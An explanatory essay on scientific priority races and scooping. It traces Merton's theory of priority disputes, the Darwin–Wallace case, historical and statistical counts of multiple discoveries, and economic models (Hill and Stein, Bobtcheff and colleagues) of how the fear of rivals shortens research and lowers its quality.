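# Priority races and scooping in science and their effect on research quality

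## Credit for being first, and what is meant by research quality

In science, priority is the credit that goes to the person or team who first makes a discovery public. Much of what scientists compete for is recognition, in the form of citations, appointments, prizes and sometimes a law or species named after them. The priority rule is the convention that all or most of the recognition for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. That person gets "the lion's share of the credit", according to Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, and a second team that independently reaches the same result a month later gets less. Several teams often see the same opportunity at once, so they race to publish. Charles Darwin complained in the 1840s that rewarding scientists for being first produced careless work. The rule also has defenders, who think that without it scientists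 would work less hard and share less of what they find.

### Why scientists care about being first

The rule is about as old as the scientific journal, and it began at least in part as a way to get investigators to share their work. In the seventeenth century many of them hid their findings, or shared them only with a few correspondents, because they feared theft. The chemist Robert Boyle complained of "philosophical robbery", meaning that people took ideas from his unpublished manuscripts as they circulated. Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, had too few papers worth printing. The sociologist Robert K. Merton recounts in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (1970) that Oldenburg offered men like Boyle protection for their claims to have been first if they published promptly in the journal.

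Merton gave what is still the standard explanation of priority disputes in a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. A farmer can own a field and an inventor can hold a patent, but a scientist who publishes a discovery gives it away, since anyone may then use it. The only property the scientist keeps in the discovery is other people's acknowledgement of who found it, so a scientist who loses that acknowledgement has no other claim to it.

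Merton concluded that quarrels over priority come from the norms of science itself. The institution prizes originality, so scientists learn to treat being first as proof that they have done their job. He thought vanity was an inadequate explanation, because people known for their modesty fought over priority too, and bystanders with no claim of their own joined in, often with real indignation. Vanity does not explain why anyone would be angry on another person's behalf, but the belief that a rule has been broken does.

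Merton returned to the subject after James Watson's memoir *The Double Helix* (1968) had persuaded many reviewers that racing for priority was a vice of modern, crowded science. His counterexamples go back centuries. After lightning killed the physicist Richmann and the Russian Academy of Sciences cancelled its meeting, Mikhail Lomonosov still asked to read his paper on electricity, in case it lost its novelty. Isaac Newton drafted at least twelve versions of a defence of his priority over Leibniz in inventing the calculus, packed the Royal Society committee that judged the dispute, and anonymously wrote a preface to one of its reports. Merton attributed this to pressure from the value newly placed on originality. But Newton is a poor test of the theory, because vanity would explain his behaviour just as well. Modest scientists are better evidence, and Darwin's case is among the best documented.

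### Darwin and Wallace

Darwin conceived of natural selection in 1838, wrote a sketch of it in 1842 and a longer essay in 1844, showed the essay to the botanist Joseph Hooker, and went on collecting evidence. In 1856 the geologist Charles Lyell urged him to publish a short version before somebody else published the idea. Darwin replied in a letter of 3 May that he could not give a fair sketch because every proposition needed so many facts behind it. He wrote, "I rather hate the idea of writing for priority", but said he would certainly be vexed if anyone published his doctrines before him. Hooker had also worried that a short essay would take away the novelty of the big book, and Darwin agreed in a letter to him of 11 May that this would grieve him "beyond everything". He still started a sketch three days later.

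In February 1858 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, then collecting in the Malay Archipelago, arrived independently at Darwin's idea of natural selection. He wrote it up and posted it to Darwin within a week. Darwin wrote to Lyell on 18 June 1858 that Wallace could not have made a better abstract of Darwin's 1842 sketch if he had had it in front of him, and that "all my originality, whatever it may amount to, will be smashed". Lyell and Hooker then sent the Linnean Society, a London society of naturalists, extracts from Darwin's 1844 essay, part of a letter he had written in 1857 and Wallace's paper. The society heard all three on 1 July 1858, and Wallace learned of the reading afterwards by post.

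Natural selection was a *multiple*, a discovery that two or more people or teams make independently. A discovery made only once is a *singleton*. Hooker and Lyell wrote in their letter to the Linnean Society of 30 June 1858 that Darwin and Wallace had conceived the same theory "independently and unknown to one another". Darwin and Wallace had also been in a *priority race*, which means that two or more teams are working on the same result at the same time, whether or not they know of each other. Wallace knew from their correspondence that Darwin was preparing a large work on species and varieties, but he did not know that it contained the same theory as his own.

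A rival *scoops* a team by publishing the same or nearly the same result first. Wallace would have scooped Darwin if he had sent his essay to a journal, but he sent it to Darwin, which allowed the two men's friends and correspondents to arrange for them to share credit.

The *priority premium* is the extra credit that the first team receives over the second. Wallace gave a stark estimate of it in his *Acceptance Speech on Receiving the Darwin-Wallace Medal* (1909), saying that if Darwin had published the theory of natural selection after ten, fifteen or even eighteen years of work, "I should have had no part in it whatever." He thought a fair division of credit would have been proportional to the time each had spent on the work before their joint announcement, or twenty years to one week. In present-day structural biology the premium is much smaller. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority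 in Science*, by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025), found that scooped teams receive 21 percent fewer citations, and a 2023 version of the paper described such races as "not winner-take-all".

Two more terms describe the project itself. *Potential* is how important people expect a project to be before anyone has done it. The origin of species attracted so many researchers because its potential was enormous. Wallace called the search for it a "truly Olympian race" that had occupied biologists from Buffon and Erasmus Darwin to Richard Owen and Robert Chambers. *Maturation* is the time a team spends on a project between successfully starting it and releasing it. Darwin let his theory mature for twenty years, and Wallace for about a week. Wallace, who called himself the "young man in a hurry", said he had a place in the race only because Darwin wanted to perfect the work.

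The letters support Merton. In a letter to Hooker of 13 July 1858, Darwin confessed that he had "fancied that I had grand enough soul not to care" and had found himself mistaken. He had half written a letter giving up all priority to Wallace, and said he would have stood by it but for Lyell and Hooker. Darwin disliked the contest but still felt the loss, and others pressed his claim, though they were close friends of his and hardly neutral. Wallace's conduct is harder to reconcile with vanity, since he used a ceremony in his own honour to tell the audience that newspapers had been giving him too much credit.

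Learning that he had a rival also changed what Darwin published. In a letter to Lyell of 26 June 1858, he worried that it would be dishonourable to publish only because he had learned privately "that Wallace is in the field". He nevertheless put aside the long manuscript he had been writing and began an abstract, which grew into *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Readers got the theory sooner but with less of the evidence. Few people would call the *Origin* rushed, but Darwin had a twenty-year start, which most scientists who discover a rival lack.

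### Good work, important work and cited work

Darwin wrote that Wallace had smashed his originality, but that his book would be no worse for it, "as all the labour consists in the application of the theory". Losing the credit would not have changed the quality of his work breeding pigeons or soaking seeds in salt water. He was separating priority from what may be called *execution quality*, which is how well someone has carried out a piece of research, regardless of how important its question is. Execution quality includes careful measurement, adequate samples, checks for error and a full description of the methods.

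Hill and Stein make the same distinction in the model behind their work on racing. In the appendix to *Race to the Bottom* (2025), they define the value of a finished project as its potential multiplied by its quality. Quality depends on how long the scientist lets the project mature, while potential is fixed by the choice of question, so the scientist can affect only quality once the work has begun.

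Darwin had met the conflict between being first and doing the work well ten years before Wallace's letter, over barnacles. Zoologists commonly put the name of the person who first described a species after the species name, so the rook is *Corvus frugilegus* Linn., for Linnaeus. In a letter to Hooker of 6 October 1848, Darwin called this "a direct premium to hasty work, to naming instead of describing". He set out the complaint at length on 29 January 1849 in a letter to Hugh Edwin Strickland, a zoologist who had helped to draw up the British Association's rules for naming animals. Darwin protested that every genus of barnacle had half a dozen names, and that not one species in any of them had a careful description. Two or three lines on the most obvious external features were enough to attach a naturalist's name to an animal permanently. The patient anatomical work that would have made the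 description useful to others added nothing to that reward.

Darwin also compared zoology with mineralogy and chemistry, where people did not put their own names to new substances. In mineralogy, he wrote to Strickland on 4 February 1849, there was "no rage to merely name"; people took up the subject only if they meant to work it out, because their standing depended on doing it ably. This is one exasperated expert's impression, and minerals differ from barnacles in more than the custom of naming. Darwin himself thought that botany, which had the same custom as zoology, had suffered less from it because the characters of plants are more obscure. If he was right, a reward for being first does most harm where a slapdash version of the result is easy to produce and still earns credit.

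His remedy was to drop the describer's name and refer readers to a good standard work on the species. The species would have kept its oldest name, but the describer would have lost the personal advertisement. For some familiar barnacles, he wanted to go further and keep the names everyone used, even though an obscure German author had published other names earlier.

Strickland defended priority in his reply of 31 January 1849, and anyone who wants to replace the rule still has to answer his argument. Priority depends on the date of a description, which is a fact, rather than on its merit, which is a matter of opinion. He and the ornithologist G. R. Gray had separately worked out the names of birds by the rule of the oldest name, and they almost always agreed. Where they did not, one of them had made a mistake that could be tracked down. A rule that gave the honour to the best description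 would need a judge, and it would never settle a name, since somebody with better instruments could improve on the description twenty years later and claim it. Strickland conceded the point about incentives, though, admitting that the appended name tended "to encourage vanity and slovenly work". He proposed that a committee should rank publications on new species by merit and hold the worst up to shame. Darwin eventually gave way on the names and used the German's *Conchoderma* in his own monograph.

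Citation counts, which record how often later papers refer to a given one, are convenient but unsuitable here as a measure of quality. Papers attract citations because their questions matter, so a sloppy paper on a central problem can easily get more than an excellent one on a side issue. They also attract citations for having come first, as the 21 percent gap shows. And people can cite only papers they have seen. Strickland imagined the neglected German as a poor village doctor in Pomerania who had printed his barnacle monograph, possibly the best one written, in a provincial magazine of perhaps a hundred copies.

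These faults would especially distort a study of racing. Projects with the highest potential tend to draw the most rivals, and they would collect citations even if every team had cut corners, so citation counts could make racing look good for quality when it was bad. In a comparison of winners with losers, the losing paper would look worse merely because it was second. Studying racing therefore requires a measure of the work itself that doesn't depend on who finished first. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have one. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), with standard scores for such things as how closely the proposed structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein use those scores to measure quality.

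### Two expectations about the reward

The argument for rewarding whoever is first is that it gives scientists a reason to start early and work hard and, because only publication secures the claim, a reason to tell others what they have found. Oldenburg's bargain with Boyle depended on this incentive to publish. Lyell and Hooker appealed to the value of disclosure when they told the Linnean Society they were thinking of "the interests of science generally" as well as Darwin's and Wallace's claims. Publication let other naturalists start building on natural selection without waiting for Darwin's complete work.

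The same incentive may also lower the quality of research. An extra month of work usually improves a project, but it also gives every rival another month to publish. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists weigh these two effects when they decide how long a project should mature. A scientist who fears a rival will stop sooner and skip work that would have improved the project, such as repeating a measurement or checking an awkward result. Since important questions attract the most rivals, the model implies that scientists will rush most on the questions where mistakes matter most.

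Merton pointed out that the norms of science require scientists to make new knowledge available as soon as possible but also to avoid rushing into print, without specifying where one duty ends and the other begins. A race can get a result published both sooner and with more faults, and its overall effect then depends on how serious the faults are and whether anyone corrects them. The pressure exists only where scientists believe that somebody else may be close behind. Darwin kept working at his own pace for two years after Lyell warned him that he might be scooped, but he was planning an abstract within a month of receiving Wallace's essay.

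## Historical counts of discoveries made more than once

Darwin learned from Wallace's letter that he had a rival. Most scientists have to guess whether they have one, and how much they should worry depends on how often two people reach the same result. Scholars have searched the history of science for such cases, called multiples. They have found many, but they disagree about what fraction of all discoveries are multiples.

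### The lists

The best-known early list appeared in "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas. They searched histories of science and technology for discoveries and inventions with two or more independent claimants, and recorded the names and dates. Their list includes sunspots, oxygen, the telegraph and the conservation of energy. It has 148 entries, and they thought they could have extended it considerably, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. In most cases the claimants came within a decade of each other, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*.

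Ogburn and Thomas used the list to argue that inventions depend less on exceptional people than on the state of a culture. Once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and enough investigators are paying attention to a problem, somebody will solve it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, found versions of this idea in Macaulay, Comte, Engels and many others, and its main elements already in Francis Bacon, so the theory had itself been discovered more than once. He complained that hardly anyone had developed it in all that time, and that people who noticed multiple discoveries had compiled a short list and gone no further.

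In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) drew on 264 multiples, or discoveries made more than once, that he and Elinor Barber had examined. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, four in 17 and five in 6. The remaining 11 had between six and nine discoverers each. In about a fifth of the cases the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart.

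Those intervals matter because not every multiple discovery was a priority race. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it found that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent on a similar idea in 1926. A good part of Merton's collection probably consists of rediscoveries like this one, in which the later scientist didn't know there was anyone to race.

### Merton's argument that multiples are the rule

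In a 1961 paper, Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons. He called singletons "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", whereas most people would see them as the normal case and multiples as the exception. *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces the passage.

Part of Merton's evidence came from discoveries that only seemed to be unique. Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished, and other scientists made the same discoveries after his death. If his papers had been lost, historians would credit each of those results to the later scientist alone. Merton also pointed to scientists who were well into a piece of work but gave it up when they read that somebody else had finished it. Each of them would have turned a singleton into a multiple if the news had come later. These *forestalled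 multiples* seldom leave a trace, since few people publish an account of a discovery they were about to make.

Merton also took scientists' behaviour as evidence that multiple discovery is common. He argued that they hurry and keep secrets because they expect someone else to make the discovery if they do not. The historian John Hedley Brooke considered this one of Merton's more plausible arguments. The evidence is still indirect, because scientists can fear rivals who do not exist.

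The theory left some room for genius. Merton thought that other scientists would eventually have made the discoveries of a genius such as Newton or Kelvin, but that it would have taken many of them and more time.

In the 1963 paper, Merton also conceded that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. He warned that if a funding agency cut the number to one to avoid duplication, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable".

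### How common multiples are outside the lists

The most obvious weakness of the lists is that their compilers went looking for multiples. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* points out that the lists establish only that several people can have the same idea. To learn how often this happens, one has to start with a set of discoveries chosen for some other reason and count the multiples among them. Historians make the problem worse by writing most about great discoveries, which several people were probably searching for and which gave disappointed claimants the most reason to protest.

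In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions and researched whether anyone else had been working on each one. He found more than one independent effort of some kind for 105 of them (55 percent). For 72 (38 percent), at least two efforts had succeeded or come close. The proportion with multiple efforts hardly changed over the period.

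These figures are high, but well short of the legal scholar Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams independently invented "almost all" significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's sample still contains only inventions important enough for Wikipedia's timeline. He wanted to study obscure ones too, but doubted he could, because nobody has written the history of most of them.

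Counts of repeated discovery in ordinary research are far lower. Clancy describes a study by Painter and colleagues of evolutionary medicine, a field that borrows many of its ideas from elsewhere. They found 3,488 technical words that first appeared in the field's papers between 2007 and 2011 and appeared again in a later year. For 197 of these words, or 5.6 percent, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Some of those pairs must be two papers by the same author, so Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery is nearer 2 or 3 percent. Hill and Stein found competing teams on about the same share of protein structures.

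American patents give an even lower rate. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had filed first, so the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed much the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and gets a rate of 0.02 percent. This surely understates duplicated invention, since it leaves out anyone who didn't apply because they saw that a rival had filed.

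The importance of the discoveries probably explains much of the large gap between 38 percent and 3 percent, since more people work on problems that are widely seen as important. Clancy finds some support for this in patents too. When examiners reject an application for lack of novelty, they are more likely to cite a valuable earlier patent than a worthless one. He concludes that a discovery picked at random would probably have had no second discoverer for decades, but that the most promising ideas each have several people pursuing them. A scientist working on an obscure question therefore has little reason to hurry, though lists of famous cases may suggest otherwise.

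### What counts as the same discovery

Every count also depends on how strictly the person counting defines "the same". The conservation of energy is a standard entry on the lists. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn identified twelve men who had grasped some part of the idea between about 1830 and 1850. Some had worked out how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces, while others held a more philosophical belief that all the forces of nature were forms of a single one. Hardly any two of them had said the same thing, and Kuhn thought that their statements look like one discovery only to people who already know the finished theory. Although the twelve were not racing for one result, Kuhn still regarded it as a historical puzzle what had set them all thinking along similar lines.

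The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that lists of inventions group different things under one general label as if they were the same invention. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons, for example, both invented a "steam turbine" in the 1880s, but their machines were quite different. Whether they count as a multiple depends on the purpose of the count. It should include de Laval if the purpose is to learn whether the world would have had steam turbines without Parsons, but probably not if the purpose is to learn whether de Laval could have deprived Parsons of credit for his own design.

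Potter's count depends on how broadly a multiple is defined. His wider total of 105 includes cases in which the rival only described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, as Lilienfeld did, or made a serious attempt and failed. Excluding these cases removes almost a third of the multiples. Potter also had to decide which efforts were independent. He excluded Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber because Hancock seems to have started by taking apart a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but in many other cases the record was too thin for him to be confident.

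Multiple discoveries should be easier to identify in mathematics, since one can compare two theorems to see whether they assert the same thing. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, gathered many examples, including Kuratowski's theorem on which networks can be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing. Multiples are clearly more than an artefact of loose description. Whitty also looked for causes and trends in the collection but found only "tenuous connections".

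### Testing for forestalled multiples

Merton's claim about forestalled multiples is difficult to test because whenever a discovery has only one discoverer, a defender can say that the others heard the news and stopped. A longer list of discoveries would not solve this problem. But if the claim is true, duplication should fall when news travels faster, which researchers can check.

A change in American patent practice provides one such check. In 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues compared applications from just before and just after the change. Clancy reports that they found earlier publication led to 5 to 15 percent fewer later applications that overlapped with a pending one. So some inventors drop or alter a project when they learn that somebody is ahead of them,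 as Merton described. But most of the overlap remained, and an overlapping claim often falls short of a full reinvention.

War and politics have also cut scientists off from each other for years at a time. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the two sides' scientists stopped meeting at conferences. If most discoveries were forestalled multiples, each side should have started making the other's discoveries independently. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two camps and found that they grew less alike with each year of the war. The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet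 mathematicians had done extensive work on similar problems.

These cases count against the strong form of Merton's thesis, though they do not refute it. Merton thought discoveries became inevitable when people shared a stock of knowledge and focused on the same problem. Isolation removes both conditions, as well as keeping researchers from hearing about each other's results. Each side may also have duplicated the other's most important results and missed only the lesser ones. Clancy suggests checking this by taking the hundred most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West and looking for American equivalents.

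He also calculates what a low rate of duplication would mean over twenty years. If a discoverer gives up an idea, and the chance that somebody else will publish it is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody publishes it in that time is between 54 and 67 percent. For an important idea, with an annual chance of 10 percent, it is only 12 percent. Merton's rule therefore fits important ideas much better than those with an annual chance of 2 to 3 percent.

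### Multiples as a matter of chance

Several scholars have tried to get more out of the lists with a simple model of luck. Imagine a large stock of possible discoveries and a large number of scientists, each with a small chance of making any one of them. If the attempts are independent, the number of times that scientists make a given discovery follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. When each discovery draws μ successes on average, the probability that it draws exactly k is

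P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated repeated discovery with a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for an apple on a tree that has a thousand apples. About 368 of the apples are reached by no one, another 368 by one person, and 264 by two or more.

The proportion of multiples follows directly. Nobody can count discoveries that nobody made, so the 368 untouched apples drop out. That leaves 632 discoveries, of which 264, or 42 percent, are multiples. If the average rises to three, only 5 percent of the possible discoveries go unmade and 15 percent have a single discoverer. The other 80 percent are multiples, which is 84 percent of the discoveries made. In general the share is

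(1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ)) / (1 − e^(−μ))

Tripling the number of successes thus doubles the share of multiples. A field will produce many of them if enough capable people work on a limited set of problems, even without a special intellectual climate.

Merton's collection matches Price's apples surprisingly well:

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries, average of one |
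|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 368 |
| One | not collected | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five | 6 | 3 |
| Six or more | 11 | fewer than 1 |

The numbers no longer match in the last row, where Merton had eleven cases and chance would produce at most one. The average may differ between problems, with a few attracting many researchers, or historians may have searched more thoroughly for claimants to the most famous discoveries. The table can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

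The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton collected a larger set of 579 multiples and found that a chance model fitted them well, with an average of about 0.8 discoverers per possible discovery. He took this as evidence against inevitability, because with an average that low, nearly half of the possible discoveries would have no discoverer. He called these "nulltons". The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner replied in 1983 that the attempts are not independent, because scientists talk to each other. In their model, each success makes a further one less likely, as the news spreads and others turn to something else. The model expresses Merton's forestalling mathematically, and they thought it fitted the historical record better than pure chance.

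Simonton then ran computer simulations to see how much such refinements matter. In some, scientists learned of each other's successes and failures, and in others, discoveries varied in difficulty. All the versions produced the same distribution of doubles, triples and so on, but different numbers of nulltons, the discoveries that nobody made. Because nulltons cannot be counted, the lists of recorded multiples are little help in choosing between quite different accounts of how science works.

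The 42 percent figure has a similar weakness, because Merton collected no singletons and their number had to be extrapolated from the multiples using the model. When researchers counted both in ordinary research, the share of multiples was around 3 percent. In Price's model, that corresponds to an average of only about 0.06 successes per possible discovery, so no single average can describe both the famous cases and everyday science.

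### Finding twins through citations

Compiling cases from history books is slow and favours the famous. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, hoped to find cases more systematically through citations. In *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, Garfield (2004) recalls that one aim of the index was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication. He often found duplicates by looking for papers that cited the same earlier work. In 1962, after reading Merton's article on multiples, Garfield sent him samples of the index, and Merton replied that he was working on a problem that needed this kind of evidence.

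Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, turned the idea into an automatic method in a 2020 paper on what he calls "idea twins". When two teams have found the same thing, later papers tend to cite them next to each other in one set of brackets. If many papers do this with the same pair, specialists in the field are in effect treating the two as one discovery. This partly answers Kuhn's objection, because specialists decide what counts as the same discovery, though they too decide afterwards.

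Bikard's program searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and found 10,927 such pairs. Clancy describes other signs that these were simultaneous discoveries. The two papers used similar language and appeared close together in time, often back to back in the same issue, which is one way editors acknowledge a tie.

The program could find a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and at least three papers that cited both were available in full text. Nobody has reported how many of PubMed's 29.3 million papers qualify. Dividing the 10,927 pairs by all of PubMed's papers gives roughly one pair for every 2,700. If one paper in ten qualifies, there is one pair for every 270 eligible papers, and if one in a hundred does, one for every 27. The method also misses scooped teams that gave up or published something nobody cited. These teams lost the most from the race, so a study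 of the pairs alone would understate the harm of losing.

Twin papers are more useful for comparisons. Important ideas get more citations and attract better-equipped teams, so it is usually hard to separate the effect of a team from the effect of its idea. Comparing two papers with the same idea largely removes that difficulty.

### Duplication and the quality of the work

Lists of multiple discoveries record names and dates, but not how carefully anyone worked. Their compilers also chose discoveries that turned out to be right. Two teams that rushed the same mistake into print are therefore unlikely to appear, even though such cases are directly relevant to whether racing harms research quality.

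People have believed that rivalry spoils research. Merton quotes followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon complaining in the 1820s that the fear of a competitor made a scientist "conduct in haste and isolation work requiring deliberation". Merton himself blamed the emphasis on originality for many premature publications meant to stake a claim. Sigmund Freud persuaded a reluctant Josef Breuer to publish their joint work early because the psychologist Pierre Janet had anticipated some of Breuer's results. Freud later looked back fondly on the years after that collaboration ended, when he had no rivals and his publications "could always lag far behind my knowledge". These examples illustrate how a rival leaves less time for work to mature before publication, but none includes a measure of whether the work suffered.

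Duplication can also improve what science as a whole knows, even if each team has hurried. Merton argued that when two teams reach the same result independently, each confirms the other. He admitted that scientists had sometimes arrived independently at the same error, and two teams that rely on the same faulty instrument or assumption will agree without being right. A second discovery also makes it more likely that other people will notice, since many published findings have gone unnoticed until somebody made them again. For these reasons he rejected the view that every discoverer but one is superfluous. He thought duplication may be wasteful on routine problems that anyone who tries can solve, but that several attempts at a difficult and important problem make a solution more likely. He wanted to know how many attempts were worthwhile, and admitted that he had barely formulated the problem.

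A second team can confirm a discovery only if it finishes its own work. Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection independently, and naturalists could read both accounts. A team that abandons its project after losing the race confirms nothing, and if the winner cut corners, the people best placed to notice have moved on to other work.

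## Models of why racing could help or harm

Economists and philosophers have used formal models to study the effects of racing, because lists of past discoveries cannot show how good the work would have been without a rival. In models of how long scientists spend on a project, racing mostly does harm. In models of which projects they choose, the priority rule does some good but also draws too many people to the same project. A statistical argument also implies that several careful teams working on one question can leave readers with less reliable findings than a single team would.

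### When to stop working and publish

In the model behind Hill and Stein's work on racing, two scientists have the same idea at about the same time, and neither can see how far the other has got. Each first puts money and effort into getting the project started, for instance by writing a grant proposal or trying to grow a protein crystal. The probability of a successful start, g, rises with the investment. A scientist who has started then chooses how long to let the project mature, m, so as to maximise

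e^(−rm) P Q(m) [πa + (1 − π)b]

Here P is the project's potential and Q(m) is its quality, which rises towards 1 at a slowing rate as the work goes on. The scientist finishes first with probability π. The first team earns a share a of the project's value in credit, and the second team a smaller share b. The term e^(−rm) discounts later rewards at an annual rate r.

The scientist should stop when another week would add no more to the quality, in percentage terms, than it costs in delay and risk. With no possible rival the only cost is delay, so the right moment comes when the growth rate of quality has fallen to r:

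Q′(m)/Q(m) = r

To bring in a rival, Hill and Stein assume that the other scientist may have started at any time from D years earlier to D years later, with every date equally likely. If both plan to work for about the same time, each extra bit of waiting lowers the chance of winning at a rate of g/2D per year. Hill and Stein show that the condition for stopping then becomes

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + (g/2D)(a − b) / [(1 − g/2)a + (g/2)b]

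The added term is the rate at which waiting reduces the scientist's expected credit. It is zero if there is no chance of a rival or if both teams get equal credit. It is large when a rival is likely, when the two teams probably started at about the same time, and when the winner gets most of the credit. Since quality grows more slowly as the work goes on, a larger right-hand side means that the scientist stops earlier, with a worse result. The model's first prediction is therefore that scientists spend less time on a project, and do lower-quality work, when a rival is more likely.

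This condition does not depend on the project's potential. Potential multiplies the whole reward, so it scales the gain from another month's work and the loss from being beaten by the same factor, and the factor cancels. Potential matters only at the earlier stage, when scientists decide how much to invest in getting started. If a promising project attracted no more investment than a dull one, a rival would be no more likely, scientists would take at least as long over it, and the expected payoff would be higher, so they would want to invest more. The second prediction is therefore that projects with higher potential draw more investment and are more likely to end in a race.

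Together these imply the third prediction, that scientists finish high-potential projects faster and do them worse. In the model, potential lowers quality only by attracting rivals. A team with exclusive access to the most important protein in the world would spend just as long on it as on a trivial one.

### How much rushing to expect

To gauge the rough size of the effect, suppose that quality follows Q = 1 − e^(−m), so that a project reaches 63 percent of its potential after one year and 86 percent after two. Suppose also that r is 0.1, that a rival is present with probability 0.9, and that the two start within a year of each other. If h is the right-hand side of the condition above, quality at the stopping point is 1/(1 + h).

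| Situation | Maturation (years) | Quality | Quality after discounting for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Credit splits 56 to 44 | 1.76 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Credit splits 71 to 29 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Winner takes all | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Hill and Stein measured a split of roughly 56–44 in structural biology, but structural biologists believed it was roughly 71–29. Scientists act on the split they believe in. In this example, the true penalty for losing lowers quality from 0.91 to 0.83, and overestimating that penalty lowers quality further to 0.68, so the overestimate does more damage than the true penalty.

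Quality in the model also depends on the probability of a rival. With credit split 71 to 29, quality is 0.79 if the chance of a rival is 50% and 0.88 if it is 10%. At the low rates of duplication in ordinary research, the model predicts hardly any rushing.

The last column includes the benefit to society of getting results early, even rough ones, and the race still comes out worse. A scientist without rivals already loses something by waiting, through r, and so stops when further polishing is no longer worth the delay. Hill and Stein prove that a planner who cared only about the value of the result, and not about who got the credit, would choose the same moment, and a race makes scientists stop before it.

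That conclusion depends on society being about as impatient as the scientist. The winner-takes-all timing in the table would be right only if a result lost about 60 percent of its value with each year of delay, rather than the 10 percent in the example. The structure of a virus in the first months of a pandemic might lose value nearly that fast, but most protein structures would not.

The model also leaves out effort. Its scientist can choose only when to stop a project once it has started, so every month saved lowers quality. A real team that fears a rival can hire another postdoc or work weekends, and economists have long argued that contests with a large prize for the winner make people work harder. To the extent that teams respond this way, a race could bring results sooner with little loss of quality, but we can't learn from a model how much they do.

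### Rivals in the dark

Hill and Stein took the choice of when to stop from an earlier model in *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013). In that model, a pioneering discovery opens a new field, then two researchers each have a breakthrough at a random time and keep it secret. Neither knows whether the other is already in the race. The first to publish gets everything.

If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, each researcher should stop when the paper's discounted value is growing no faster than λ. Bobtcheff and colleagues give an example in which the paper's value grows by 5 percent a year and the researcher discounts the future at 10 percent. A researcher without a rival would work on the paper for 13.86 years. With a rival, if each researcher has a breakthrough after one year on average, the time falls to 0.93 years. The paper's value doubles over the longer period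 but rises only about 5 percent over the shorter one. The drop in time is far larger than in the table above, partly because quality improves so slowly in this example that a researcher without a rival would work for more than a decade.

Bobtcheff and colleagues also found that when researchers get better at developing ideas, they wait longer to publish, because each extra month of work is worth more relative to the risk of being scooped. When they get better at having ideas, they publish less mature work, because each has more reason to fear being scooped by the other. For the same reason, if breakthroughs become more frequent as a subject becomes more popular, researchers who have their ideas late spend less time developing them than those who had theirs early. In a field that is going out of fashion, papers become rarer and better developed.

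This complicates Hill and Stein's third prediction, which treats importance as a multiplier that cancels out of the decision about when to stop. But each additional month of work may add proportionally more value when the question is important, say because a careful answer has uses that a rough one lacks. Researchers then have a reason to take longer, which works against the pressure from rivals. The theory alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

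When rivals are unequal, Bobtcheff and colleagues found that a "hare", who has breakthroughs more often than a "tortoise", lets each idea mature for longer. The hare has less reason to fear being scooped because the tortoise is probably still waiting for an idea. If the hare becomes faster still, the tortoise rushes even more. The version published four years later (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) extends the result to researchers who differ in how efficiently they develop their ideas, and again the more efficient one waits longer. A difference in quality between two labs in the same race may therefore reflect their different fears of being scooped as well as their different abilities.

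Secrecy protects quality in this kind of race, although scientists usually regard it as a drawback of competition. If both researchers knew that they had had the breakthrough at the same moment, each would want to publish just before the other, so they would publish at once, and the work would have no value. They can take time over their work only because neither knows where the other stands. However, neither model lets a team show that it is far ahead. If a team could do so, its rivals might give up, and it could then finish without hurrying. Greater openness could therefore slow a race down or speed it up, depending on how close the teams are.

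### When small samples are the shortcut

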